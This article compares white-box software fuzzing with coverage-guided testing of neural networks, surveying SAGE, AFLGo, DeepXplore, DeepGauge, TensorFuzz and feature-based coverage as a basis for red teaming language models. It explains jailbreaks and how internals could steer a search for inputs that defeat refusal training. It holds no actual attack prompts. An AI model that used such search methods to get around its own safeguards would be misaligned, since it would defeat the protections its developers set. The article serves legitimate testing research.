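# Red teaming guided by model internals, compared with white-box program fuzzing

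## How programs are fuzzed and what a neural network offers in place of code

Fuzzing tests software by running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for errors. Red teaming is the comparable practice for AI models, in which testers look for inputs that make a model behave in ways its developers tried to prevent. In both cases there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the results depend on how the tester chooses what to try next. Some fuzzing tools choose inputs by analysing the program's code. A neural network has little code to analyse, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers called weights. A tester with white-box access can read those weights, along with the model's activations (the numbers its neurons and layers produce as it processes an input) and its gradients (which give the effect of a small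 change in one quantity on another). The question is how far these readings can guide the search for a model's failures, as code guides the search for bugs.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box fuzzing

The name "fuzzing" goes back to 1990. Line noise had caused crashes during remote logins, which prompted Miller and colleagues to feed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities. Between 25% and 33% of the programs crashed or hung (Ichikawa, 2025, *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing*).

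Researchers usually sort fuzzers by how much they observe of each run. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes three groups. A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals and uses the results to construct new inputs systematically, which takes much longer per input. A grey-box fuzzer collects only partial information that is quick to obtain, such as which code each run executed, and uses the time saved to run more tests. The boundaries are loose, and Manès and colleagues had to use judgement in placing some tools.

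Most fuzzing today is grey-box and guided by coverage, the share of a system's internal parts or states that a set of tests has exercised. *BullsEye* (Ralli and Coppa, 2026) describes how the reference tool, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), works. Before the campaign starts, AFL inserts a small snippet ahead of every basic block, a stretch of code with no branch inside it. The snippets record each jump from one block to the next in a 64-kilobyte table. AFL also keeps a queue of seeds, inputs that it will modify. A scheduler picks a seed and gives it an amount of "energy", the number of modified copies to make. Seeds that run fast or reach unusual code get more. The mutation stage flips bits and bytes, adds small numbers, inserts values that often cause trouble, and splices pieces of different seeds together. When a mutated input produces a jump that no earlier input produced, AFL adds it to the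 queue as a new seed.

The remaining component is the test oracle, which decides whether a run has failed. AFL counts a crash as a failure. In Ichikawa's pseudocode, the black-box and coverage-guided loops differ in only two lines, one that assigns energy and one that checks whether a surviving input is interesting enough to keep. AFL's information about a program's internals affects the search only through those two lines.

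Manès and colleagues define a fuzzing oracle as any program that decides whether an execution violates a given security policy. Checking for crashes is convenient, but it misses errors that overwrite memory without stopping the program. Ralli and Coppa therefore added two checks that raise an artificial crash when data runs past the end of a buffer.

### Solving for a hard branch

Coverage feedback works poorly when a single comparison guards the faulty code. Take this program, where x is a 32-bit integer:

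```
def check(x):
    y = 3 * x + 7
    if y == 1042:
        crash()
    return y
```

Only x = 345 reaches the crash. A black-box fuzzer that picks x at random has one chance in 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, on each try. At 5,000 runs per second it would need about ten days on average. Coverage feedback does not shorten the search, because x = 344 and x = 9 run the same code and neither counts as progress. Modern grey-box fuzzers partly solve this with what Ralli and Coppa call comparison-guided mutation. The fuzzer logs both sides of every comparison, looks for one of the two values in the input and replaces it with the other. That would work for a test such as "x equals 1042". Simple substitution fails here because the program compares 3x + 7, a value that does not appear in the input.

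Symbolic execution handles the case directly. It runs the program on an unknown in place of a number, so y becomes the expression 3x + 7 and each branch becomes a condition on x. Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") alternates between ordinary runs and this kind of analysis. Cha, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Dynamic Symbolic Execution by Automatically Learning Search Heuristics*, give the procedure in general form. An ordinary run, say with x = 0, yields a path condition: the conjunction φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ of all the branch outcomes along the way. The tool then chooses a branch i, keeps the conditions before it, negates the condition at i, and passes the result to a constraint solver:

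φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬φᵢ

The example has one condition, 3x + 7 ≠ 1042. Solving its negation gives x = 345, and the second run crashes on that input.

The number of paths through a program usually grows exponentially with the number of branches, so a concolic tester can visit only a small fraction of them and needs a rule for choosing which branch to negate next. Cha and colleagues compared the existing rules and found that none did well consistently. One of the best-regarded rules covered the most branches in one program but covered fewer than random choice did in another.

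A tester can also skip the solver and force the program down the branch, whatever the value of x. In *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2008) object to tools that do this because the resulting crash may depend on data that no real run could contain. A related problem affects the testing of embedded devices. In *Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes*, Ghinami, Pontes Tresolavy and colleagues (2026) observe that fuzzers which make up a device's register values, without simulating the device itself, run fast but raise many false alarms.

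### What SAGE found

Godefroid and colleagues introduced SAGE (Scalable, Automated, Guided Execution), Microsoft's white-box fuzzer for Windows programs that read files. SAGE records a run on a well-formed file, then replays the recording with every byte of the file treated as an unknown. Replays are slow, so SAGE extracts as many tests as it can from each one by negating every condition on the path in turn, whereas a depth-first search would negate only the last. Godefroid and colleagues call this method generational search. SAGE scores each new file by the number of code blocks it executes that no earlier file did, and expands the highest-scoring file next.

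The best-known result concerns a flaw in the Windows code that reads animated cursor (ANI) files. Microsoft issued an emergency patch for it in April 2007. The flaw appears only if a file contains at least two "anih" records. Microsoft had fuzzed this code extensively by black-box methods and missed the flaw, apparently because every seed file had just one such record. SAGE also started from a file with one, and had no description of the file format. Its first run produced 341 branch conditions. After 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 tests on a single processor core, it had turned a neighbouring record into a second "anih" record and crashed the parser.

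SAGE found more than 30 new bugs in shipped applications, but its guidance was rough in the same experiments. In one search of a media player's file parser, a symbolic replay took 25 and a half minutes on average, while an ordinary test took seconds. The share of solved inputs that failed to follow their predicted path was often above 60%, partly because SAGE did not model multiplication, pointers and some processor instructions exactly. Coverage was also less closely linked to bugs than Godefroid and colleagues had expected. Several searches found all their distinct crashes early and then covered more code without finding new ones. The researchers based these observations on two applications and advised caution.

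The method's use at scale is stronger evidence for it than those measurements. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2012) reports on more than 400 machine-years of SAGE runs at Microsoft. SAGE found about a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Testers typically ran it last, after other methods such as static analysis and black-box fuzzing had missed those bugs. The figure is therefore good evidence of what white-box search adds to other methods, but weaker evidence of how the methods compare, because nobody ran them with equal computing resources.

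Bounimova and colleagues also break down one symbolic run of a large Office application on a 47-kilobyte file. The program executed about 1.5 billion instructions, from which SAGE derived 25,958 constraints. Of the negated constraints, 2,980 had a solution and became new tests. The other 22,978 had none, so no input could follow the same earlier branches and then take the opposite branch at that point. Replay and solving together took 3,698 seconds, or about 1.2 seconds per new test. In the magazine article *SAGE* (2012), the developers advised starting with black-box fuzzing on code that nobody has fuzzed before and adding white-box fuzzing once the easy bugs are gone.

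### Steering towards a chosen target

Coverage is the wrong goal for a tester who already suspects a particular line, perhaps because a programmer has just changed it. Directed fuzzing minimises the distance to a chosen target instead. Early directed tools relied on symbolic execution. Böhme, Pham and colleagues (2017), in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing*, replaced constraint solving with optimisation. Their tool, AFLGo, computes in advance how many steps separate each block of the program from the target. The distance of an input s is then the mean over the set B(s) of blocks that it executes:

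D(s) = (1 / |B(s)|) · Σ d(b), summed over all b in B(s)

Early in a campaign, AFLGo gives this number little weight and explores. Later, it multiplies a seed's energy by a factor between 1/32 and 32, depending on how close the seed comes to the target.

Böhme and colleagues aimed AFLGo at the code change that had introduced Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let outsiders read a server's memory. AFLGo exposed the flaw in 19 minutes on average over 30 runs. Katch, a directed tool built on symbolic execution, had not exposed it after 24 hours. AFLGo could generate and run several thousand inputs per second, which made up for its crude guidance. On Katch's own benchmark, the two tools together reached up to 42% more targets than either did alone, so Katch's symbolic execution still reached some targets that AFLGo missed.

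Counting steps between blocks gives two inputs the same distance if they stop at the same branch, even if one is a single byte away from passing and the other is nowhere near. To fix this, Ralli and Coppa's fuzzer, BullsEye, reads the values on both sides of the comparison and scores how closely they match. On 40 sites of known vulnerabilities in the software of routers, cameras and similar devices, it reproduced all 40, against 35 for the best of four other grey-box fuzzers, and it was 9.5 to 72.5 times as fast on average. All five ran on the same emulator, which makes the comparison fair in one respect, but that emulator builds on an old version of AFL. Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBAFLGO* that directed fuzzers have seen little practical use partly because their developers build on outdated baselines and compare against them. BullsEye's speed-ups may therefore shrink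 against a modern undirected fuzzer.

BullsEye's change is still useful for thinking about neural networks. It turns a yes-or-no branch into a quantity that a search can reduce gradually, and nearly every quantity inside a neural network already has that form.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, so testing every one is impossible even at that short length.

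The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which a typical layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Both blocks read from a running vector at each position, the residual stream, and add their output to it. If r is the residual stream entering a layer, a the output of the attention block and m the output of the feed-forward block, the next layer receives

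r′ = r + a + m

An activation is any of these intermediate results, from a single neuron's value to a layer's whole output vector. Each layer adds to the same vector, the residual stream, so a tester can read it at any depth, compare it between prompts, or add their own vector to it.

A model first processes the entire prompt in a single pass, called prefill, and then generates the response one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input. A tester who needs only the activations on the prompt can save time and compute by stopping after prefill, because producing an answer to read may take hundreds of generation steps.

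Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. This behaviour is called refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A judge, which may be a person, a set of rules or another language model, reads the response to decide whether the jailbreak worked. The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which an attack produces the unwanted behaviour.

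### How far the correspondence goes

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) provides the closest formal link between programs and networks. Sun and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers, whose neurons commonly use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u), which equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off for a given input. Sun and colleagues treat the activation pattern, which lists every neuron as on or off, as the counterpart of a program path. As long as the pattern stays fixed, the network computes a linear function, which a solver can handle. As with path explosion in programs, the number of patterns grows quickly. There can be up to 2^n patterns for n neurons, and Sun and colleagues consider it intractable to cover them all in any network of practical size.

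| In program fuzzing | In a neural network | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, taken or not | Sign of a neuron's input, on or off | Many language models use smooth functions with no exact "off" |
| Path | Activation pattern | Neighbouring patterns often give almost the same output |
| Code coverage | Share of neurons or patterns that the tests have exercised | Several rival definitions exist |
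| Crash | Response that a judge marks as a failure | The judge can be wrong |
| Constraint solver | Gradient | A solver finds an input or proves that none exists; a gradient gives only a local direction |
| Distance to a target block | Distance to a chosen internal state | Possibly no prompt produces that state |
| Forced branch | Activation that the tester edits directly | Both can create states that no input produces |

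Language models have no good counterpart to two features of programs, a specification and repeatable behavior. Even without a written specification, a program should not crash, so a crash from a real input is a real fault. For image classifiers, Sun and colleagues found a substitute by counting it as a failure when two nearly identical images receive different labels. No comparable rule settles whether a paragraph of text is harmful, so a judge has to decide, and the judge's errors enter the results. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 responses are real failures, and that a judge catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the 990 harmless ones. It will report about 59 failures, and roughly five out of six will be false. An automated search adds to the problem because it collects whatever the judge flags, including mistakes. Behavior is also hard to repeat because models commonly choose each token partly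 at random, so a prompt that worked once may fail on the next try.

The other is branching. Except in designs that send each token through only some of the model's blocks, a transformer performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every prompt of a given length. An ordinary coverage tool would therefore report almost the same coverage for a recipe request as for a successful jailbreak. The computed values differ between prompts, but they vary continuously, so a guided search must use either thresholds that the tester picks, such as "this neuron is above zero", or the continuous values themselves.

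### A network small enough to check by hand

Two neurons are enough to compare search methods exactly. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be uniform between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network fails when h₁ + h₂ is above 0.99.

The neurons switch on and off along the two diagonals of the unit square, which cut it into four triangles of equal area, one for each activation pattern. In the right-hand triangle, both neurons are on and their sum is 2x₁ − 1, so the network fails wherever x₁ is above 0.995, a strip with an area of 0.004975. In the bottom triangle, only h₁ is on, and the network fails in a corner near (1, 0) with an area of 0.000025. In the top triangle, only h₂ is on, and the network fails in a corner of the same size near (1, 1). In the left-hand triangle, both neurons are off and the network cannot fail.

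The total failing area is 0.005025, so a black-box tester who draws points at random needs 1/0.005025, or about 199, tries on average to find a failure. There is still a 37% chance of finding nothing in 199 tries, and the tester needs 595 tries to have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

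## Measures of coverage for neural networks

A random search of the two-neuron network runs about 198 passing tests before its first failure and makes no use of them. A coverage-guided search would build further tests from any of them that exercised something new inside the network. Researchers have proposed dozens of coverage measures for networks but have not agreed on a unit equivalent to a program's blocks and jumps. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and sorted the measures for feedforward networks, which have no loops. About 35% of these measures follow paths through several layers, 33% count single neurons, 27% treat a layer as a whole, and 4% look at the connections between neurons. Most need only the activations, not the weights or gradients.

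### Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed the first of these measures. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold t. For a test set T and a network with neurons N,

NC(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Neuron coverage assumes that each neuron tends to respond to its own feature of the input, so a neuron that no test has activated represents a learned rule that no test has checked. Pei and colleagues supported this with a 268-neuron network that reads handwritten digits. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, out of about 84 active for each image, while two images of different digits shared only 46. Ordinary code coverage could not make such distinctions, because ten random inputs executed every line of code for each of the 15 networks in the study.

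In the two-neuron network, a single test can bring neuron coverage to 100% while exercising only one of the four activation patterns. The input (0.8, 0.6) gives h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0.4, so both neurons are above zero. The test passes because their sum, 0.6, is well below 0.99. No later test can raise the coverage score, so it can't guide the rest of the search.

As inputs are added, neuron coverage rises more slowly in larger networks, and the rate depends so heavily on the threshold that a coverage figure means little without it. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a finding that 25 random images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activate nearly all the neurons of a digit classifier. Pei and colleagues used a stricter rule for some of their measurements, rescaling each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and setting the threshold at 0.75. Under this rule,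 the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks.

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, uses coverage to generate tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree. Disagreement acts as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the new inputs. The search runs as follows:

1. Take a seed input that all the networks assign to the same class c, and pick one network j at random.
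2. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
3. Compute the gradient, with respect to the input x, of the joint objective

   obj(x) = Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x), with the sum over all networks k other than j

4. Adjust the gradient to keep the input realistic, for example by changing every pixel of an image by the same amount, as a change of lighting would.
5. Move the input a small step along the adjusted gradient. If the networks still agree, return to step 2. If they disagree, save the input, update the list of activated neurons and go on to the next seed.

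Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first two terms keep the other networks predicting class c while pushing network j away from it. The last term rewards activating the unused neuron, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms.

DeepXplore found thousands of disagreements. In one, a driving network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road, then turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version. To isolate the effect of the coverage term, Pei and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 MNIST seeds with and without it, three times each. The term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. It also moved the generated images further from their seeds. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile, because a raw count can include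 many variants of one fault. However, distance from the seed measures only how much an image changed, and the experiment did not count distinct faults.

### Finer divisions of a neuron's range

A single threshold discards most of what an activation contains. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, low(n) and high(n), and divide that range into k equal sections. The k-multisection coverage of a test set is the share of all these sections that some test reaches:

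KMNC(T) = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k · |N|)

Outputs beyond the training range count separately. If U is the set of neurons that some test pushes above high(n), and L the set that some test pushes below low(n), then boundary coverage is

NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 · |N|)

Strong activation coverage counts only the neurons whose values go above their usual range, |U| / |N|. The reasoning is that training data shape a network's behaviour inside that range, while values outside it may lead to behaviour that training never corrected.

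Two further measures compare neurons within a layer. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that have ranked among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Top-k pattern counting makes one list per test of the k most active neurons in every layer, and counts how many different lists a test set produces.

These finer measures take longer to fill, but the number of test inputs limits the coverage they can reach. Each input reaches at most one section per neuron, so with k sections per neuron, m inputs can cover at most m/k of the sections. Ma and colleagues tested VGG-19, a large image classifier, with 5,000 images and 10,000 sections per neuron, so coverage could not exceed 50%. They measured 13.5%, compared with 37% to 40% for small digit-recognition networks tested with 10,000 images. They suggest that the larger networks' size and complexity may explain the gap, but the lower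 cap could also explain part of it.

The pattern count has the opposite fault on large networks. The same 5,000 images gave 4,999 different patterns on VGG-19, even when only the most active neuron in each layer counted. A fuzzer that kept every input with a new pattern would keep almost all of them, so its search would be random. The rule is much more selective on the smallest digit network, which has 52 neurons, where 10,000 images gave only 76 such patterns.

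Ma and colleagues also added adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, to the ordinary test set. On one digit-recognition network, this raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They conclude that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. None of these measures can fall as a test set grows, so a fair comparison would also measure coverage after adding the same number of ordinary images instead.

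Section and boundary coverage are also limited because they treat neurons one at a time. In the two-neuron network, the input (0.997, 0.5) gives h₁ = h₂ = 0.497. The sum is 0.994, so the network fails, yet each neuron is near the middle of its range from 0 to 1. The failure comes from the combination of the two values, so no boundary on a single neuron would show that the input is unusual.

### Sign changes and the aviation rule

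Software testers have a standard way to deal with combinations. Guidance for the most critical aviation software requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome independently. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Four tests are enough:

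| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, and they produce different decisions. The same is true of tests 3 and 4 for the second condition, and of tests 1 and 4 for the third. Trying every combination would take eight tests, and the number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of conditions.

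Sun and colleagues apply the rule to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their sign-sign criterion applies to a pair of neurons, i in one layer and j in the next. Two inputs cover the pair if neuron i switches between on and off, every other neuron in its layer keeps its state, and neuron j also switches. Three variants account for continuous activations. In value-sign coverage, no neuron in the earlier layer switches, but their values change enough to switch j. In sign-value coverage, i switches and j changes substantially without switching. In value-value coverage, nothing switches, but both values change substantially. The tester has to define what counts as a substantial change.

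Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, but not vice versa. On ten small digit-recognition networks, their tool covered 87% to 100% of the neuron pairs under this criterion. Between 6% and 19% of the test pairs it produced were adversarial examples. Covering the neuron pairs required a constraint solver, or a gradient search for larger networks.

The criterion is weaker than the aviation rule in one respect. A neuron can change a great deal while staying on, whereas a condition in a program that keeps its truth value has not changed. For example, when the input to the two-neuron network changes from (0.998, 0.999) to (0.8, 0.6), h₁ switches on, h₂ stays on, and the network goes from failing to passing. With failure as the decision, this pair satisfies the sign-sign criterion for h₁. But h₁ adds to the sum that causes failure, so switching it on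 cannot have prevented the failure. The network passes because h₂ fell from 0.997 to 0.4.

The strictest measure of this kind requires a test for every activation pattern that the network can produce. Large networks have far too many patterns to test, but the two-neuron network has only four. The inputs (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) each produce a different pattern, and all four tests pass. Because the patterns have equal areas, random draws take an average of 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 8.3, tests to cover all four, but an average of 199 to find the first failure. Tests can cover every pattern and still find no failures, because the failing region is a thin strip inside a pattern that a passing test has already covered.

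### Distance from the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object that counting discards how far an activation lies from anything the network has processed before. They measure that distance directly and call it surprise. Let α(x) be the vector of activations that input x produces. The likelihood version estimates how densely the training activations cluster around α(x):

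f(x) = (1/|T|) · Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)), summed over the training inputs xᵢ

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

T is now the training set, and K is a bell-shaped function that peaks at zero. An input's surprise increases as the region around it becomes less crowded.

The distance version is for classifiers. It finds the training input xₐ of the same predicted class whose activations are closest to those of x, then the training input x_b of any other class that is closest to xₐ:

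DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(xₐ)‖ / ‖α(xₐ) − α(x_b)‖

The ratio is high when x is far from its own class relative to the gap between the classes. Kim and colleagues expect inputs near the boundaries between classes to be the most informative. The ratio has no clear meaning for tasks without classes, such as choosing a steering angle or generating open-ended text.

Surprise scores a single input. To score a test set, Kim and colleagues divide the range of surprise from 0 to an upper limit U into equal buckets and calculate the share of buckets that contain at least one test. They want tests at every level of surprise up to U, but not beyond it, because the strangest inputs may have nothing to do with the task, such as a photograph of a traffic sign given to a network that classifies animals.

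Coverage depends on the choice of U as well as on the tests. Suppose there are ten buckets and five tests, with surprise values of 0.3, 0.7, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9. With U = 2, the tests fill five buckets and coverage is 50%. With U = 10, they fill two and coverage is 20%. The distance version is also slow. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, found that it needed more than 12 hours to assess one test set for ImageNet, a large image collection, because it compares every test with about a million stored training activations.

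### TensorFuzz and the nearest neighbour

Odena and Goodfellow replaced the training data with the search's own history. In TensorFuzz, an input is new if its activations lie further than a distance L from all those the search has stored:

min ‖α(x) − a‖ > L, taken over all stored activation vectors a

This rule is designed to work on any architecture, and it does not assume that neurons switch on and off or that layers run in a fixed order. Storing only the network's final scores, or the layer just before them, often gave good results.

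The rest of TensorFuzz follows the loop of a grey-box fuzzer such as AFL, and its search uses no gradients. It starts with a collection of valid inputs and picks one at random, favouring recent additions on the theory that they are more likely to lead to new activations. It then mutates the input, adding noise to an image or inserting, deleting or replacing a character in a text. The network runs on a batch of these mutants and returns their activations, along with any other values the test oracle uses. TensorFuzz adds mutants with new activations to the collection and records those that meet the failure condition as findings.

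Odena and Goodfellow first looked for numerical errors, meaning outputs that are not valid numbers. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation and confirmed that no image in the dataset triggered an error. TensorFuzz found one in all ten runs, while a random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Odena and Goodfellow note that a gradient search might not help here, because there is no easy way to measure how close an ordinary output is to an invalid one. They then compared a classifier with a copy that stored its numbers at half the precision. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but for about 70% of the images it tried, TensorFuzz found a small change that made the classifiers disagree. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements.

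The third experiment came closest to testing a modern language model. Odena and Goodfellow trained a small network to continue text in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time. They measured novelty on the network's internal state after it had read the opening text, which is equivalent to a language model's state after prefill. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz made the network produce six of ten forbidden words, while random search made it produce one. They ran each method only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

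The distance L determines what counts as new, as thresholds and sections do in the other measures, and Odena and Goodfellow offer no general rule for setting it. If L is too small, every mutant counts as new, as with the patterns of VGG-19, and if it is too large, the collection stops growing. The measure also has no maximum, so it can show that a search is still reaching new states but not how much of the network remains untested.

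### Covariance within a layer

Yuan and colleagues argue that the layer is the right unit, because the neurons in a layer vary together and encode features jointly. Their measure, neural coverage (NLC), uses two standard statistics. The variance of a neuron shows how widely its output spreads over the tests, and the covariance of two neurons shows how far they rise and fall together. For a layer l with mₗ neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all these numbers, divides by mₗ², and sums over the layers:

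NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) · Σᵢⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so the formula covers both. It needs no threshold, sections or distance. It is also easy to update when a batch B of tests arrives after an existing set A. With means μ, covariance matrices Σ, and |A| and |B| for the number of tests in each, the new matrix is

Σ = (|A| · Σ_A + |B| · Σ_B) / (|A| + |B|) + |A| · |B| · (μ_A − μ_B)(μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ / (|A| + |B|)²

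The calculation never revisits the old tests. But variance can fall when new tests resemble the average of the old ones, and a coverage measure should never decrease. Yuan and colleagues therefore accept an update only when it raises the value.

They checked whether the measures could rank test sets by diversity. For a network that judges the tone of film reviews, they compared the real test reviews with two artificial sets, made by shuffling the words of only 100 reviews. One was as large as the real set and the other was ten times as large. NLC gave the real reviews 1,280, the large shuffled set 133 and the small one 11, which is the intended order. Neuron coverage put the large shuffled set above the real reviews at all three thresholds they tried. The comparison exposes the bias towards larger sets in a measure that can only grow as tests are added.

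The table shows several of the measures for the two-neuron network. The first column of results is for the input (0.8, 0.6) alone, and the second is for the four passing tests, one per activation pattern. The last two columns each add a fifth test to those four, either (0.99, 0.5), which passes with a sum of 0.98, or (0.997, 0.5), which fails with a sum of 0.994.

| Measure | One test | Four tests | Plus a passing test | Plus a failing test |
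|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Activation patterns | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four sections per neuron | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| States stored, with L = 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| NLC | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.028 | 0.029 |

The last three measures respond to the fifth test, unlike the first two, but they respond almost equally whether it passes or fails. Coverage increases when a test produces new internal states, so a search guided by it will find failures faster only if those tests are more likely to fail than tests that produce states already seen. Researchers have tested that assumption separately.

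### Paths and causes

Path measures track activity across several layers, much as a program path covers several branches. Guo and colleagues describe the simplest, DeepPath, which takes a sequence of connected neurons, one from each of several layers, and records whether each is on or off. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three fully connected layers of 100 neurons each contain a million such sequences, and each sequence has eight possible states.

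Later measures keep only the neurons that matter for a particular output. Several rely on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the rule for the relevance R of neuron j:

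Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼ · wⱼₖ / Σᵢ xᵢ · wᵢₖ) · Rₖ

Here xⱼ is the neuron's output, wⱼₖ is its weight to neuron k in the layer above, and the inner sum runs over all neurons i that feed k. The two-neuron network outputs h₁ + h₂, so both weights are 1. The input (0.8, 0.6) gives h₁ a relevance of 0.2 and h₂ a relevance of 0.4, so the path runs mainly through h₂. The input (0.8, 0.3) has the same activation pattern, so the two inputs are identical in an on-off record, but its relevances are 0.5 and 0.1, and the path runs mainly through h₁.

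According to Guo and colleagues, neuron path coverage links the most relevant neurons across layers into "critical decision paths" and measures how many of these paths the tests exercise. Hashemifar and colleagues use similar paths to locate faults. They rank paths by suspiciousness, borrowing formulas that compare a program's passing and failing runs, and then generate inputs that activate the suspicious ones. Their best version activates a path's neurons in sequence while keeping the earlier ones active. It had a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 60.61% for the best result with ordinary gradient ascent.

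Relevance still depends on a formula for dividing credit, which does not test what would happen if a neuron's output were different. Covariance does not test this either, since two neurons can vary together without influencing each other if both respond to the same part of the input. Causal coverage addresses this question. Ji and colleagues proposed one such measure in 2023, and Guo and colleagues list it among the few that count connections rather than neurons. The direct way to establish a causal link is to change one activation while holding the others fixed. An ordinary test cannot do this, because changing the input usually changes many neurons at once.

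### Features of a language model as units

In a language model, single neurons are a poor unit for another reason. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity does not tell a tester which concept a prompt has exercised. A sparse autoencoder offers an alternative. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, and many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use the form

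z = ReLU(xW), x̂ = zWᵀ

where x is the activation vector, z lists the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features, which keeps most of them at zero.

Li and colleagues define feature activation coverage on top of such a dictionary. A feature counts as active in a text if its strength exceeds a threshold at any token. A language model reads the descriptions of the features and selects those relevant to a task. Coverage is then the number of relevant features that a dataset activates, divided by the number that a large reference collection activates:

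FAC = |F(dataset)| / |F(reference)|

The ratio alone can be misleading. If the reference activates features 1 and 2 and the dataset activates features 2 and 3, coverage is 100% even though the dataset is missing feature 1. The method avoids this problem by working from the list of features that are in the reference but not in the dataset.

With random prompts, the covered share rises quickly at first and then slows down. If feature i is active in a fraction pᵢ of prompts, and the dictionary has K features, the expected share after n independent prompts is

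C(n) = (1/K) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a third of the features are active in one prompt in 10, a third in one in 1,000, and a third in one in 100,000. Ten prompts cover 22% of the features, 1,000 cover 55%, and 100,000 cover 88%. Each hundredfold increase in prompts adds about 33 percentage points. A feature counts as covered if it is active on just one token, so a long prompt covers more features than a short one even if it is no better as a test.

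Li and colleagues avoid the slow part of this curve by targeting the missing features directly. For each one, they ask a language model to write texts that match the feature's description, and they use the autoencoder to measure how strongly each text activates the feature. They then show the language model one strong example and one weak example as a guide for writing more, and keep only the new texts that activate the feature above the threshold. This resembles directed fuzzing with the missing feature as the target, except that it relies on a language model's attempts and a filter instead of a gradient or a distance.

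The procedure was designed to produce training data. Across datasets, feature coverage correlated strongly with the performance of the models trained on them (r = 0.95). On a test of instruction following, 2,000 of its synthetic examples gave results comparable to those of an earlier method that used 300,000. These results are good evidence that the features capture something useful about a dataset. The same procedure could write red-teaming prompts for features that earlier prompts had missed, but the evidence for this use is only indirect, because examples that train a model well don't necessarily make it fail.

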